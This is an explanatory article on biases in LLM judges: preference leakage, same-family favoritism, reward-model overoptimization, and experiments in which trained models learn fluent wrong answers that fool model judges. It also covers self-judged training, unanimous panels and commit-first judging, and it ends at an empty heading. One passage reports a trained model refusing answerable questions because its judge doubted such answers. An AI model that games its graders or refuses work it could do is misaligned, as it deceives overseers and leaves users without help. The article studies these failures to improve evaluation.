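Li and colleagues suggest that DPO leaks less because training on pairs reduces memorization, but the amount of information the student gets from the judge may matter more. A 300-word answer written by the judge contains 300 words of its style, while a choice between two responses indicates only which one the judge preferred. The student also learns little from DPO about a habit that the accepted and rejected answers share. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed both the training method and the author of the training text at once. It also didn't test the common practice of fine-tuning a model on those of its own answers that an outside judge rated highest.

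The DPO effect may not be real. The score was 7.7 percent on Arena-Hard but 2.7 percent on AlpacaEval. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the pair with no significant effect, reached 4.5 percent on one set of reworded instructions. The researchers' significance tests cover only the main fine-tuning experiments.

A low score also doesn't mean that a developer can safely let the training judge grade the result, because the score detects only differences between the two judges. If GPT-4o and Gemini rewarded the apologies in the shop's emails equally, the score would be zero even though both judges had raised every grade for the wrong reason.

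Diluting the teacher's data reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues kept 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of the teacher's answers and replaced the rest with answers from people or from a mixture of other models, so the total stayed at 30,000. The bias score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which the bias vanished.

### What the judge responds to

The judges were poor at recognizing their own students. When asked whether a single answer came from a model trained on their data, GPT-4o was right 41.0 percent of the time, compared with 53.2 percent for Gemini and 41.8 percent for Llama 3.3. When they had to pick their student's answer out of two, the figures were 52.0, 44.2 and 29.8 percent. Li and colleagues describe this as close to guessing. Llama's 29.8 percent is well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that it could distinguish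 the students to some extent but often picked the wrong one.

The students' answers do carry traces of their teachers. The researchers trained BERT, a small and much older language model, to sort answers by which of the three teachers the student had learned from. It sorted 82.4 percent of new answers correctly, against 33 percent for guessing. A judge can respond to such traces without identifying their source, as the familiarity theory of Wataoka and colleagues would predict.

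Li and colleagues tested which traces matter by having another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the answers to neutralize their style, format or wording while keeping the meaning. They replaced Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available, with Gemini 2.0 as a judge.

| Version of the answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama 3.3 and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style neutralized | 9.0% | 14.6% |
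| Format neutralized | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording neutralized | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Any kind of rewriting could lower the score, but in the Llama column, rewording had almost no effect, while changing the style or format lowered the score by about four points. Still, at least half of the original bias remained in both pairs after every kind of rewriting.

The bias was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on writing and programming. It was also generally larger for smaller students. Among the Llama 3 students, for example, the average bias score fell from 26.8 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23.4 percent at 8 billion. Li and colleagues suspect that a small model mostly learns the surface features that recur in its teacher's answers, such as the format.

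### Correcting the bias

To test possible remedies, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answer pairs that people had already compared. They measured error bias, which is how often GPT-4 picks the favored model's answer when people preferred the other model's, minus how often it rejects the favored model's answer when people preferred that one. If those rates are 30 percent and 12 percent, the error bias is 18 points.

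The error bias started at 17.8. Warning GPT-4 against favoritism left it at 18.3, paraphrasing left it at 18.7, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it only to 15.6. Applying a single correction to all pairs, estimated on a held-out set, raised it to 20.7. Only contextual calibration had a large effect, lowering the error bias to 7.3. This method estimates the bias separately for each kind of comparison from similar held-out examples, then subtracts it.

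It isn't clear how much of this concerns preference leakage. The main text describes pairs in which one answer comes from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, but the appendix describes GPT-4's own answers being compared with its students'. If the appendix is right, the 17.8 points would largely measure ordinary self-preference.

The evidence from public leaderboards is weak. AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as its judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena, where people vote. The two leaderboards also use different questions, and a shift of one or two places for three models could have many causes.

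### Judges and candidates from the same family

Two models from one developer usually share a design and much of their training data, so a judge might favor a model from its own developer even if it wrote none of that model's training answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Every family supplied a judge and a candidate, and no judge scored its own answers. Each judge compared all six pairs of candidates on 194 prompts, with the answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. A candidate received a full point if it won in both orders and half a point if the verdict flipped.

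An obvious way to look for favoritism is to ask whether a judge gives its own family more support than it gives the others. Awuni and colleagues show why this is misleading. They write the average support that judge family j gives candidate family c as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where b_c is the candidate's general strength and γ_jc is the extra support it gets from that particular judge. Both kinds of term average out to zero across families. For family f, the obvious comparison works out to (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff), which mixes favoritism with strength. If the candidate stays the same and the judges change, the difference between its own family's judge and the other three is

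$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

and the candidate's strength drops out. The choice matters a great deal. By the obvious comparison, Qwen favored its family by 16.0 points and Yi disfavored its own by 0.4. But Qwen's candidate was the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. With the candidate held fixed, both families got the same lift.

| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift |
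|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The lifts come from unrounded figures. All four are statistically significant, and the overall lift is 6.7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. The Llama and Qwen results are less certain than the other two because, in a second run with smaller judges, their lifts were 3.1 and 3.7 points, and neither was clearly above zero.

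A judge might favor models from its own family because it notices real merits that other judges miss. To check this, the researchers collected human labels on 400 pairs and kept the 266 where two annotators agreed. Among the pairs they could match to the judges' votes, accounting for the human verdict barely changed the family effect. However, the annotators disagreed on a third of the 400 pairs, so they may have missed smaller differences in quality.

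Familiarity again accounts for much of the association. The judges gave text from other models in their own family an average log-probability of −0.69 per token (a word or part of a word), compared with −1.38 for text from other families. These averages correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61 percent but remained significant. They caution that this doesn't prove causation, since a shared origin could make a text both more predictable to the judge and more likely to be favored by it.

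The 6.7-point lift may be too low because the judges reversed their verdict in 55.4 percent of pairs when the answers swapped places, and each reversal counts as a tie. The lift was 21.1 points among pairs with a stable verdict, but that subset gives more weight to judges who reversed less often, so 21.1 isn't a corrected estimate.

### Does the family effect hold elsewhere?

Other studies disagree about which judges favor their own families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compared different judges' ratings of the same candidate. Gemma and Llama judges gave their smaller relatives win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than the other judges did, but the Qwen judge gave its own smaller relative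 a win rate 2.8 points lower.

Tasks with checkable answers supply the ground truth that these comparisons lack. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether answers met requirements that a program could verify, such as avoiding commas or passing a software test. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed failed answers from related models by the rate for unrelated models, excluding the judge's own answers. A ratio of 1.2 would mean that the judge wrongly passes related models' failures 20 percent more often. They report that judges favored related models in much the same way as they favored themselves. Because the ratio compares different models under one judge, it could partly reflect related models' failures being harder to spot, although the researchers say the preference persists when they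 control for difficulty.

A small study with newer models found no leakage. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then graded the results on seven measures. If Claude favored models trained on Claude-written data, its grades should have risen relative to GPT's as the amount of that data grew. For correctness, graded from 0 to 1, Claude's grade minus GPT's rose by 0.109 for one model and fell by 0.053 for the other. No measure showed the predicted increase for both models.

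This is weak evidence against leakage. Even the smallest training set contained 1,000 Claude-written examples, which may have been enough to teach the style, and GPT-6.1 Sol's grades were unusual on several measures. The grading format may also matter. DeShong and colleagues had each answer graded by itself, while Li and colleagues used pairwise comparisons, as did Awuni and colleagues. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons than when judges scored answers separately. The same may be true of a judge's preference for models trained on its outputs or built by the same developer, but none of these experiments tested this by changing only the grading format.

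## When does a biased judge inflate the measured gain?

A biased judge inflates the measured gain only if its bias toward the model grows during training. If it overrates both the old and new models by four points, the difference between their scores is still correct. A developer therefore can't tell from an estimate of self-preference alone whether a reported gain is too high.

### Subtracting two biased scores

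Chen and colleagues, who split a judge's score into quality, bias and noise in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, also apply that split to a second grader. Let u(s) be the true quality of a model s and b(s) the training judge's bias toward it. The training judge's score r and the audit grader's score a are then

$$r(s) = u(s) + b(s) + \varepsilon(s), \qquad a(s) = u(s) + \lambda\, b(s) + \xi(s)$$

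The terms ε and ξ are the remaining errors. The coupling λ is how strongly the audit grader shares the training judge's bias. It is 0 for a grader whose errors are unrelated to b, and 1 for the same judge used in the same way.

Subtracting the starting model's audit score from the final model's gives the measured gain. If the leftover error ξ averages zero for both models, it drops out on average, which leaves

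$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} + \lambda \times \text{growth in } b$$

This is their Proposition 2. Suppose training improves the shop's model by 2 points out of 100 and raises the bias b by 6. The measured gain is 8 points with the training judge, 5 with a grader with λ = 0.5, and 2 with an independent grader. If b had stayed the same, the measured gain would have been 2 points with all three, however large the bias was at the start.

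A biased judge can also understate the gain. If a new training set stopped the model from apologizing and b fell by 6, the model's score from the training judge would drop by 4 points even though the model had improved by 2. A grader that penalizes apologies has a negative λ, so it understates the gain when apologies become more common.

Chen and colleagues add a lower bound for loops that accept many small changes. If every accepted change raises b by at least δ, the measured gain is too high by at least λδ times the expected number of accepted changes. With λ = 0.5, ten accepted changes that each add half a point of bias inflate the measured gain by at least 2.5 points.

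### What has to hold for the bias to cancel

The scores must be on the same scale as true quality, or on a scale that converts to it linearly. A conversion that only preserves the ranking of models isn't enough, because the result depends on differences between scores.

Win rates don't meet this condition exactly. In the simple voting model behind the DBG score, a judge picks an answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the answer's advantage in quality and b is the judge's bias toward it. Suppose training raises δ from 0 to 1 against a fixed opponent. An unbiased judge's win rate rises from 50 to 73 percent. With a constant bias of 2, it rises only from 88 to 95 percent, because it started much closer to 100 percent. Converting each win rate p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), gives an increase of 1 in both cases. When win rates are averaged over many different prompts, the conversion is only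 approximate.

The other condition is that the audit grader's leftover error averages zero for every model the loop could select. Held-out test items make this plausible but don't guarantee it. For example, a developer who uses the audit items to choose among versions will tend to pick one whose errors happen to raise its score. The condition also fails if the audit grader has a separate bias toward a feature that training happens to make more common. Suppose the training judge neither rewards nor penalizes bullet points, but training increases them because the replies that state the return policy most clearly use them. An audit grader that overrates bullet points will then overstate the gain, even if it shares none of the training judge's bias.

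### Who judges, and against what

Whether the bias cancels depends on which model judges and which answers it compares. In the table, b₀ is the starting model's bias as a judge and b₁ is the newest model's.

| Comparison | Added to the true difference |
|---|---|
| The starting model scores old and new answers | b₀(new) − b₀(old) |
| The newest model scores old and new answers | b₁(new) − b₁(old) |
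| Each model scores its own answers | b₁(new) − b₀(old) |
| One judge scores the new model and an outside model | b(new) − b(outside) |

When the starting model is also the fixed judge, any self-preference raises the scores of its own answers. This doesn't affect the measured gain if the new model's answers are similar enough to get the same increase. If people wrote the new training data, the new model's answers may be less similar and get a smaller increase, which would make the gain appear too small. But if the starting model chose the training answers, the new model has learned to produce answers that the judge overrates, and the gain may appear too large.

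The newest model, used as a judge, tends to score its own answers too high, which inflates the measured gain. Suppose the true gain is 2 points and each model overrates its own answers by 3. The measured gain is then −1 point with the starting model as judge and 5 points with the newest model as judge. These average to the true gain, but only because the two biases are equal and opposite. If both judges also overrate apologies, and this adds 4 points to the newest model's answers, the measured gains rise to 3 and 9, and their average is 6, which is 4 points too high.

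In self-training, each new model often scores its own answers, so the judge changes along with the answers. The error then has two parts:

$$b_1(\text{new}) - b_0(\text{old}) = \big[b_1(\text{new}) - b_1(\text{old})\big] + \big[b_1(\text{old}) - b_0(\text{old})\big]$$

A measured gain can include criterion drift, which is a change in how strictly the judge scores. A developer can measure this drift by having the new judge rescore the old replies. Suppose the first model gave its own replies an average of 3.4 out of 5, and the next model gives its own replies 4.0. If the next model gives the old replies 3.7, half of the 0.6-point gain comes from more lenient scoring. The other half may reflect both better replies and a stronger bias toward the model's own replies.

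Chen and colleagues note that some developers check every new evaluator against a fixed external reference. This makes the evaluators comparable, but not the answers they grade.

A constant bias doesn't cancel when a developer compares its model with an outside model. If the judge overrates the developer's model by 4 points and scores the outside model accurately, two equally good models appear 4 points apart. Preference leakage was measured in such comparisons, between models that had learned from different teachers. Chen and colleagues cite the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system that improves its graders alongside the models they grade. Without the system's own grader on the panel, its proof writer only matched a human-engineered rival instead of beating it, scoring 4.03 against 4.08. A constant bias does cancel if the developer measures only the change in its model's lead over the outside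 model.

### Why training raises the bias

A draft can score higher with the judge because it is better or because it has more of what the judge overrates. If the judge consistently favors apologies, a model trained on its grades can learn to apologize more, whereas random noise in the grades gives the model no pattern to learn.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculated how selection divides between quality and error in the simplest case. If quality X and error Z vary independently among the drafts and both follow a normal distribution, the share of a higher score that reflects quality is

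$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The formula treats Z as noise, but it also applies when Z is a bias that varies independently of quality. If quality has twice the variance of the bias, two thirds of the increase in score is real. Once the drafts are nearly equal in accuracy but still differ in tone, the real share can be much smaller. For example, it is one fifth if the bias has four times the variance of quality.

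In their experiments, quality rose at first and then fell as the score kept rising, whereas this formula predicts that quality always rises with the score, only more slowly. They studied reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to give each answer a numerical score. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold standard and labeled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy and used the gold model's score to measure quality.

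For best-of-n selection, in which the proxy picks the best of n drafts, the gain in gold score followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1.0 when the proxy chooses among about 150 drafts and falls to 0.66 when it chooses among 60,000.

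Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem.

Gao and colleagues used a model as their gold standard because human labels were too expensive. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate length, longer answers raise both scores, and comparing the scores doesn't reveal the error. Gao and colleagues caution that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so real quality may have peaked earlier than the gold score did.

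They also calculated, but did not test, how much it would help to retrain the proxy on fresh labels at k points during optimization. For reinforcement learning, they modeled the gold score as d(α − β log d), and retraining would add βd log k to the final score. This benefit depends on fresh labels from the gold source. In iterated labeling, the next judge comes from the model just trained, so the calculation is no reason to expect the same benefit.

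Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same form fits methods like DPO, with GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the original setup with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of labeled comparisons, M. In their mathematical model, the expected gain in true quality can't exceed

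$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread in quality among answers, K is the KL divergence allowed from the starting model, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Increasing K beyond the logarithm can't raise the limit. With p = 1, the logarithm is 7.6 for 1,000 comparisons and 14.5 for a million, so a thousand times as many comparisons less than doubles the largest useful K.

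The highest gold score in the experiments grew about as slowly as the formula predicts, although a plain logarithm fit about as well for the smallest proxies. This supports the link between limited labels and limited gains, but the gold scores again came from a model, and the experiments reselected or reweighted existing answers without training a new model on them.

### The same pattern with an answer key

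When problems have an answer key, the gold standard is not in doubt. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math problems. The reward was a fixed model judge's estimate of whether the final answer was correct, based on the problem and the solution. The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model on 200 new problems after 150 training steps.

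| Training judge | Answers the judge accepts | Correct answers | Growth in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 56 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 42 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 11 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 31 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 47 points |

The last column is the change in acceptance minus the change in accuracy. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, a developer who trusted the training judge would have reported a 34-point gain for a model whose accuracy had fallen by 8 points.

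A judge with constant error rates would have accepted fewer answers as accuracy fell. Acceptance rose instead because the judges began accepting far more of the wrong answers. The same Qwen judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, rose from 27 percent before training to 86 percent late in training.

Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by 5.4 points, whereas its average accuracy under the model judges never rose by more than 4 points and usually ended lower. The half-billion-parameter model didn't clearly improve even with the answer key, so the judges may not be the cause of its lack of progress. However, it collapsed under the weakest judges and didn't with the answer key. The experiments used small models on one task, with two to four runs per pairing and no penalty for moving far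 from the starting model, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other settings.

### Bias without favoritism

The bias in this experiment grew even when the judge and the trained model came from different families. Both trained models were Qwen models, yet among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the bias grew least with the Qwen judge. If judges' preference for models from their own family had driven the growth, it would have been largest with that judge. The Qwen judge was also the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, which probably mattered more than family.

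The wrong answers the judge accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a mistaken setup or an arithmetic slip. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. In the one pairing for which Wang reports lengths, the wrong answers the judge accepted averaged 186 tokens and the others 183. Correcting for length or self-preference would probably have done little to reduce such errors.

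A low self-preference estimate therefore doesn't rule out an inflated gain. In the swap control of Roytburg and colleagues, a judge that favors every model's wrong answers equally has zero excess self-preference. Training on that judge's labels can still teach a model to write convincing wrong answers, which the judge then scores higher.

A judge's doubts can have a similar effect. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a trained model that refused to answer questions it could have answered correctly, because the judge had rated answers of that kind as doubtful. The same happened with a jury of several judges that shared the doubt. The paper also found that a trick spread beyond the training set if it was tied to a form of answer, as the apologies were in the shop example, but not if it was tied to one particular answer.

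The bias can grow even when nobody retrains the model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automated optimizer rewrote a model's prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of the keywords the judge rewarded. The scores rose although the added text was empty. The judge had looked reliable on the 15 code directories used to tune it, where it matched human labels 80 percent of the time, but it matched them only 51.9 percent of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

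### Why two model graders can't reveal the coupling

Suppose the training judge reports a gain of 8 points and a second model reports 5. With Δu for the true gain and Δb for the growth in bias, the two reports give

$$\Delta u + \Delta b = 8, \qquad \Delta u + \lambda\,\Delta b = 5$$

These two equations have three unknowns. The true gain could be 2 points, with bias growth of 6 and λ = 0.5. It could also be 5 points, with bias growth of 3 and λ = 0, or a loss of 1 point, with bias growth of 9 and λ = 2/3. A third model grader adds an equation but also another unknown coupling. Agreement between graders doesn't determine the true gain either. If both show a gain of 8 points, the bias may not have grown, or the second grader may share all of the growth.

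A reference grader whose errors are unrelated to b supplies the true gain, and the coupling follows:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{audit grader's gain} - \text{reference gain}}{\text{training judge's gain} - \text{reference gain}}$$

If the reference gain is 2 points, λ is 3/6, or 0.5. For the reference, Chen and colleagues suggest an executable test of the claimed property, an expert panel with measured agreement, or a fixed labeled set. Estimating λ precisely takes a lot of data. If the reference gain could be anywhere from 0 to 4 points, λ could be anywhere from 0.63 (at 0 points) to 0.25 (at 4 points).

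An estimate of λ from one project may not hold in the next, because λ depends on which biases training has strengthened. Suppose the audit grader shares the training judge's preference for length but not for apologies. If training adds 1 point of bias through length and 5 through apologies, λ is 1/6. If the amounts are reversed, λ is 5/6.

Wang's results also suggest partial coupling that varies with the judge. He gave a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge were hardly more likely than ordinary wrong answers to pass the Llama judge, and in one case less likely. On answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges, the Llama judge's false-positive rate rose 7 to 36 percent of the way from its original level to 100 percent, although some of these answers were correct and the scoring program had misread them. Chen and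 colleagues recommend reporting a model grader's agreement with a reference on answers produced after training, when errors that were once rare may have become common.

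## What happened when self-judged training was checked against correct answers?

In Wang's experiments, a separate model with fixed weights judged the answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a July 2026 preprint, C. Zhou instead trained a model on its own verdicts about its own answers. The model, a Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, answered grade-school math problems without access to the answer key, which Zhou used only for auditing. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 71.6 to 93.8 percent, while the share that were correct stayed near 20 percent.

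In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. It then acted as judge, reading each answer with its short working and scoring it from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance. The judge's instructions were to be strict and to solve the problem independently, but it could already see the proposed answer. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones to the same question and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The audit checked whether the model's final number matched the answer key on 1,319 new problems. The main figures are averages over three runs.

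### The judge–truth gap and its ceiling

The judge–truth gap is the share of answers a judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let A be the model's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate and FNR its false-negative rate (the share of right answers it rejects). The judge accepts most of the right answers and some of the wrong ones:

$$\text{pass rate} = A(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-A)\,\text{FPR}$$

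Subtracting A from both sides gives the gap:

$$\text{gap} = (1-A)\,\text{FPR} - A\cdot\text{FNR}$$

Before training, 20.9 percent of the answers from Zhou's model were correct. When the model judged its own answers, it accepted 96.4 percent of the correct ones and 65.1 percent of the wrong ones. It therefore accepted 71.6 percent of its answers overall (0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716), about 51 points more than the percentage that were correct.

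The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer. FPR is then 1 and FNR is 0, so the gap can't exceed 1 − A for any judge or task. After training, the gap was 73.5 points, close to the maximum of about 80. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, a judge can overstate its accuracy by at most 5 points.

Zhou suggests estimating the risk before training by multiplying FPR by 1 − A. This product is the first term of the gap, and it correctly ranked how severe the problem was across Zhou's experiments. Wang tried the same score on eight pairings of model and judge. It correlated at 0.88 with how badly training eventually fooled the judge, compared with 0.76 for the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With only eight pairings, that difference could easily be due to chance.

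The error rates also show that the model could learn little from the labels. Only 28 percent of the answers the judge accepted before training were correct. If the training pairs resembled the audited answers, both answers were wrong in about seven pairs out of ten, so the model mainly learned which wrong answer its judge preferred.

### More convincing answers or a more lenient judge?

Training a model on its own judgments also changes how it judges, so the rising pass rate could have come from a shift in its grading standard. Zhou showed that this was not the whole explanation by freezing the original judge and having it grade wrong answers from before and after training. The frozen judge's false-positive rate rose from 65 to 89 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44 to 93 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 60 to 89 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model.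 Because the judge had not changed, the wrong answers must have become more persuasive. They had also become shorter on average, and they looked tidy even though the arithmetic was wrong.

Training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 14 points without improving accuracy. A control run used the same data and algorithm but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. This links the inflated pass rate to training on the judge's verdicts.

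The control does less to explain why accuracy stayed flat. Even perfect labels raised accuracy by only 3 points, so this short training recipe would have produced little improvement with any judge. Zhou's result is strong evidence that a self-judged score can rise without any improvement in accuracy, but much weaker evidence that self-judging prevented an improvement.

### Judges from other families

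Zhou next gave the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to judges that had not been used to train it. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
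| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Llama seems to have degraded least, but the share of right answers it accepted still fell from 75 to 65 percent, which left it only 8 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. The outside judges thus shared much of the growth in bias, so their coupling λ was well above zero.

The unanimous panel accepted 55 percent of wrong answers in this run and an average of 65 percent across all three runs. On 255 questions, the panel newly accepted a wrong answer. On 117 of those, none of the three judges had accepted the model's earlier answer.

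After training with the panel as judge, the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges rose from 41.2 to 73.3 percent, while accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, went from accepting 56 percent of the wrong answers to 85 percent. Training against Llama alone, an outside judge, still left a gap of 40 points, compared with 61 for self-judging on the same 128 audit questions.

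### Why a unanimous vote does not help

A panel catches more errors than a single judge if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept half of all wrong answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three accept only 12.5 percent of wrong answers. But suppose half of the wrong answers are polished and half are clumsy, and each judge independently accepts 90 percent of the polished ones and 10 percent of the clumsy ones. Each judge still accepts half overall, but all three now accept 0.5 × (0.9³ + 0.1³), or 36.5 percent of wrong answers.

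Training then makes more of the wrong answers polished. Let s be an answer's plausibility and q_i(s) the probability that judge i accepts it. If the judges vote independently once s is fixed, all three accept with probability

$$q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)$$

If three judges err independently and each one's chance of accepting a wrong answer rises from 60 to 95 percent, the chance that all three accept it rises from 22 to 86 percent. Majority votes and averages have the same weakness, because more plausible answers pass more often under any rule where an extra vote in favor never hurts an answer. In Zhou's audit, the panel unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if the judges' mistakes had been unrelated.

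The argument assumes that every judge responds to plausibility and that training can increase plausibility without increasing accuracy. It doesn't apply to a panel member that runs the code or looks up the return policy, because a convincing tone doesn't change the result of either check.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and reject the candidate answer when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers after training. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before using the candidate, and accepted the candidate only if the two matched. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, calls this commit-first judging. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2 percent, even though the candidate was visible throughout. The audit had only 128 questions, and the model got about 90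 of them wrong, so 1.2 percent is roughly one mistaken acceptance.

The method works because a wrong answer passes only if the judge makes the same mistake. If the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the candidate, that can't happen more often than the judge is wrong:

$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - \text{judge's own accuracy}$$

The Qwen judge solved 93 percent of the problems by itself, so the rate should have been at most 7 percent if the judge had recomputed the answers independently. The actual rate was 71.9 percent, about ten times as high, which means the candidate must have influenced the judge.

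In a larger audit of all 1,319 problems, the judge did not see the candidate answers. It accepted about 1 percent of wrong answers and 97 percent of right ones. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This prevented a false gain, but accuracy again stayed flat.

It is less certain how much of this comes from the order of the steps, because commit-first judging also replaces a score with a mechanical match. In a related experiment with a Gemma model, the judge that solved problems itself could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256. A judge with a higher token limit should make fewer mistakes in either order.

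### When the judge cannot solve the task

Zhou tested judges on programming problems, where the judge's own answer is often wrong, without training any model on their choices. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge chose among them. When the same model was the judge, its acceptance rate for the chosen programs exceeded their real pass rate by 20 percentage points with one candidate per problem and by 59 with 16. The real pass rate rose only from 27 to 29 percent.

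When this small judge had to commit to its own solution before judging, the gap widened from 59 to 64 points because most of its solutions were wrong. The same method narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better, so even capable judges benefited much less from the method on code than on grade-school math.

Gozel found the same dependence with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python functions in twelve batches of eight, and the two best from each batch seeded the next. Half of a function's score came from tests visible to the search and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged with DeepEval, a widely used evaluation tool, in its documented setup. The table shows how many functions scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests. Each pair of numbers comes from two runs.

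| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge | Judge's own attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 | 1 of 3 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 | 0 of 3 |

In the interval task, the winning function wrongly merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. The ordinary judge identified the line responsible, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. In the duration task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed input. One commit-first run ended with functions that passed two thirds of the hidden tests, the same number as the judge's solution, while the evaluation score was 0.99.

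Gozel suggests checking that a judge can solve the tasks itself before relying on its verdicts, a check that cost about 15 pence for Claude Opus 4.8. Price was a poor guide to reliability, as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts and, as an ordinary judge, let through only 4 of 96 bad functions. Three attempts are too few to make the check decisive. Opus solved the interval task only once in three tries, yet commit-first judging worked on that task in both runs, perhaps because the judge happened to commit to a correct solution. The study covers only four small tasks, two of which were too easy to produce any failures. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

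Developers who copy default settings are unlikely to be using the method. Gozel checked 24 relevant judge configurations from eight evaluation frameworks and found none that made the judge commit to an answer before seeing the candidate. Nine told the judge to work through the problem while it could see the candidate, much like the instruction that failed in Zhou's test. All nine contain the same typing error, which shows that they come from one prompt.

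Open-ended work has no single answer to match. The shop's judge could write its own reply to the headphone customer, but a good reply from the model would differ from it in almost every word. Only a checkable part, such as whether the customer gets a refund, could be compared. Zhou proposes having the judge commit to a grading guide or executable tests instead, but didn't try it. Another option is debate, in which two models argue against each other in front of a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that training with debate can reduce how much models exploit model judges, including on tasks without an automatic check.

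### How far the self-judging result extends

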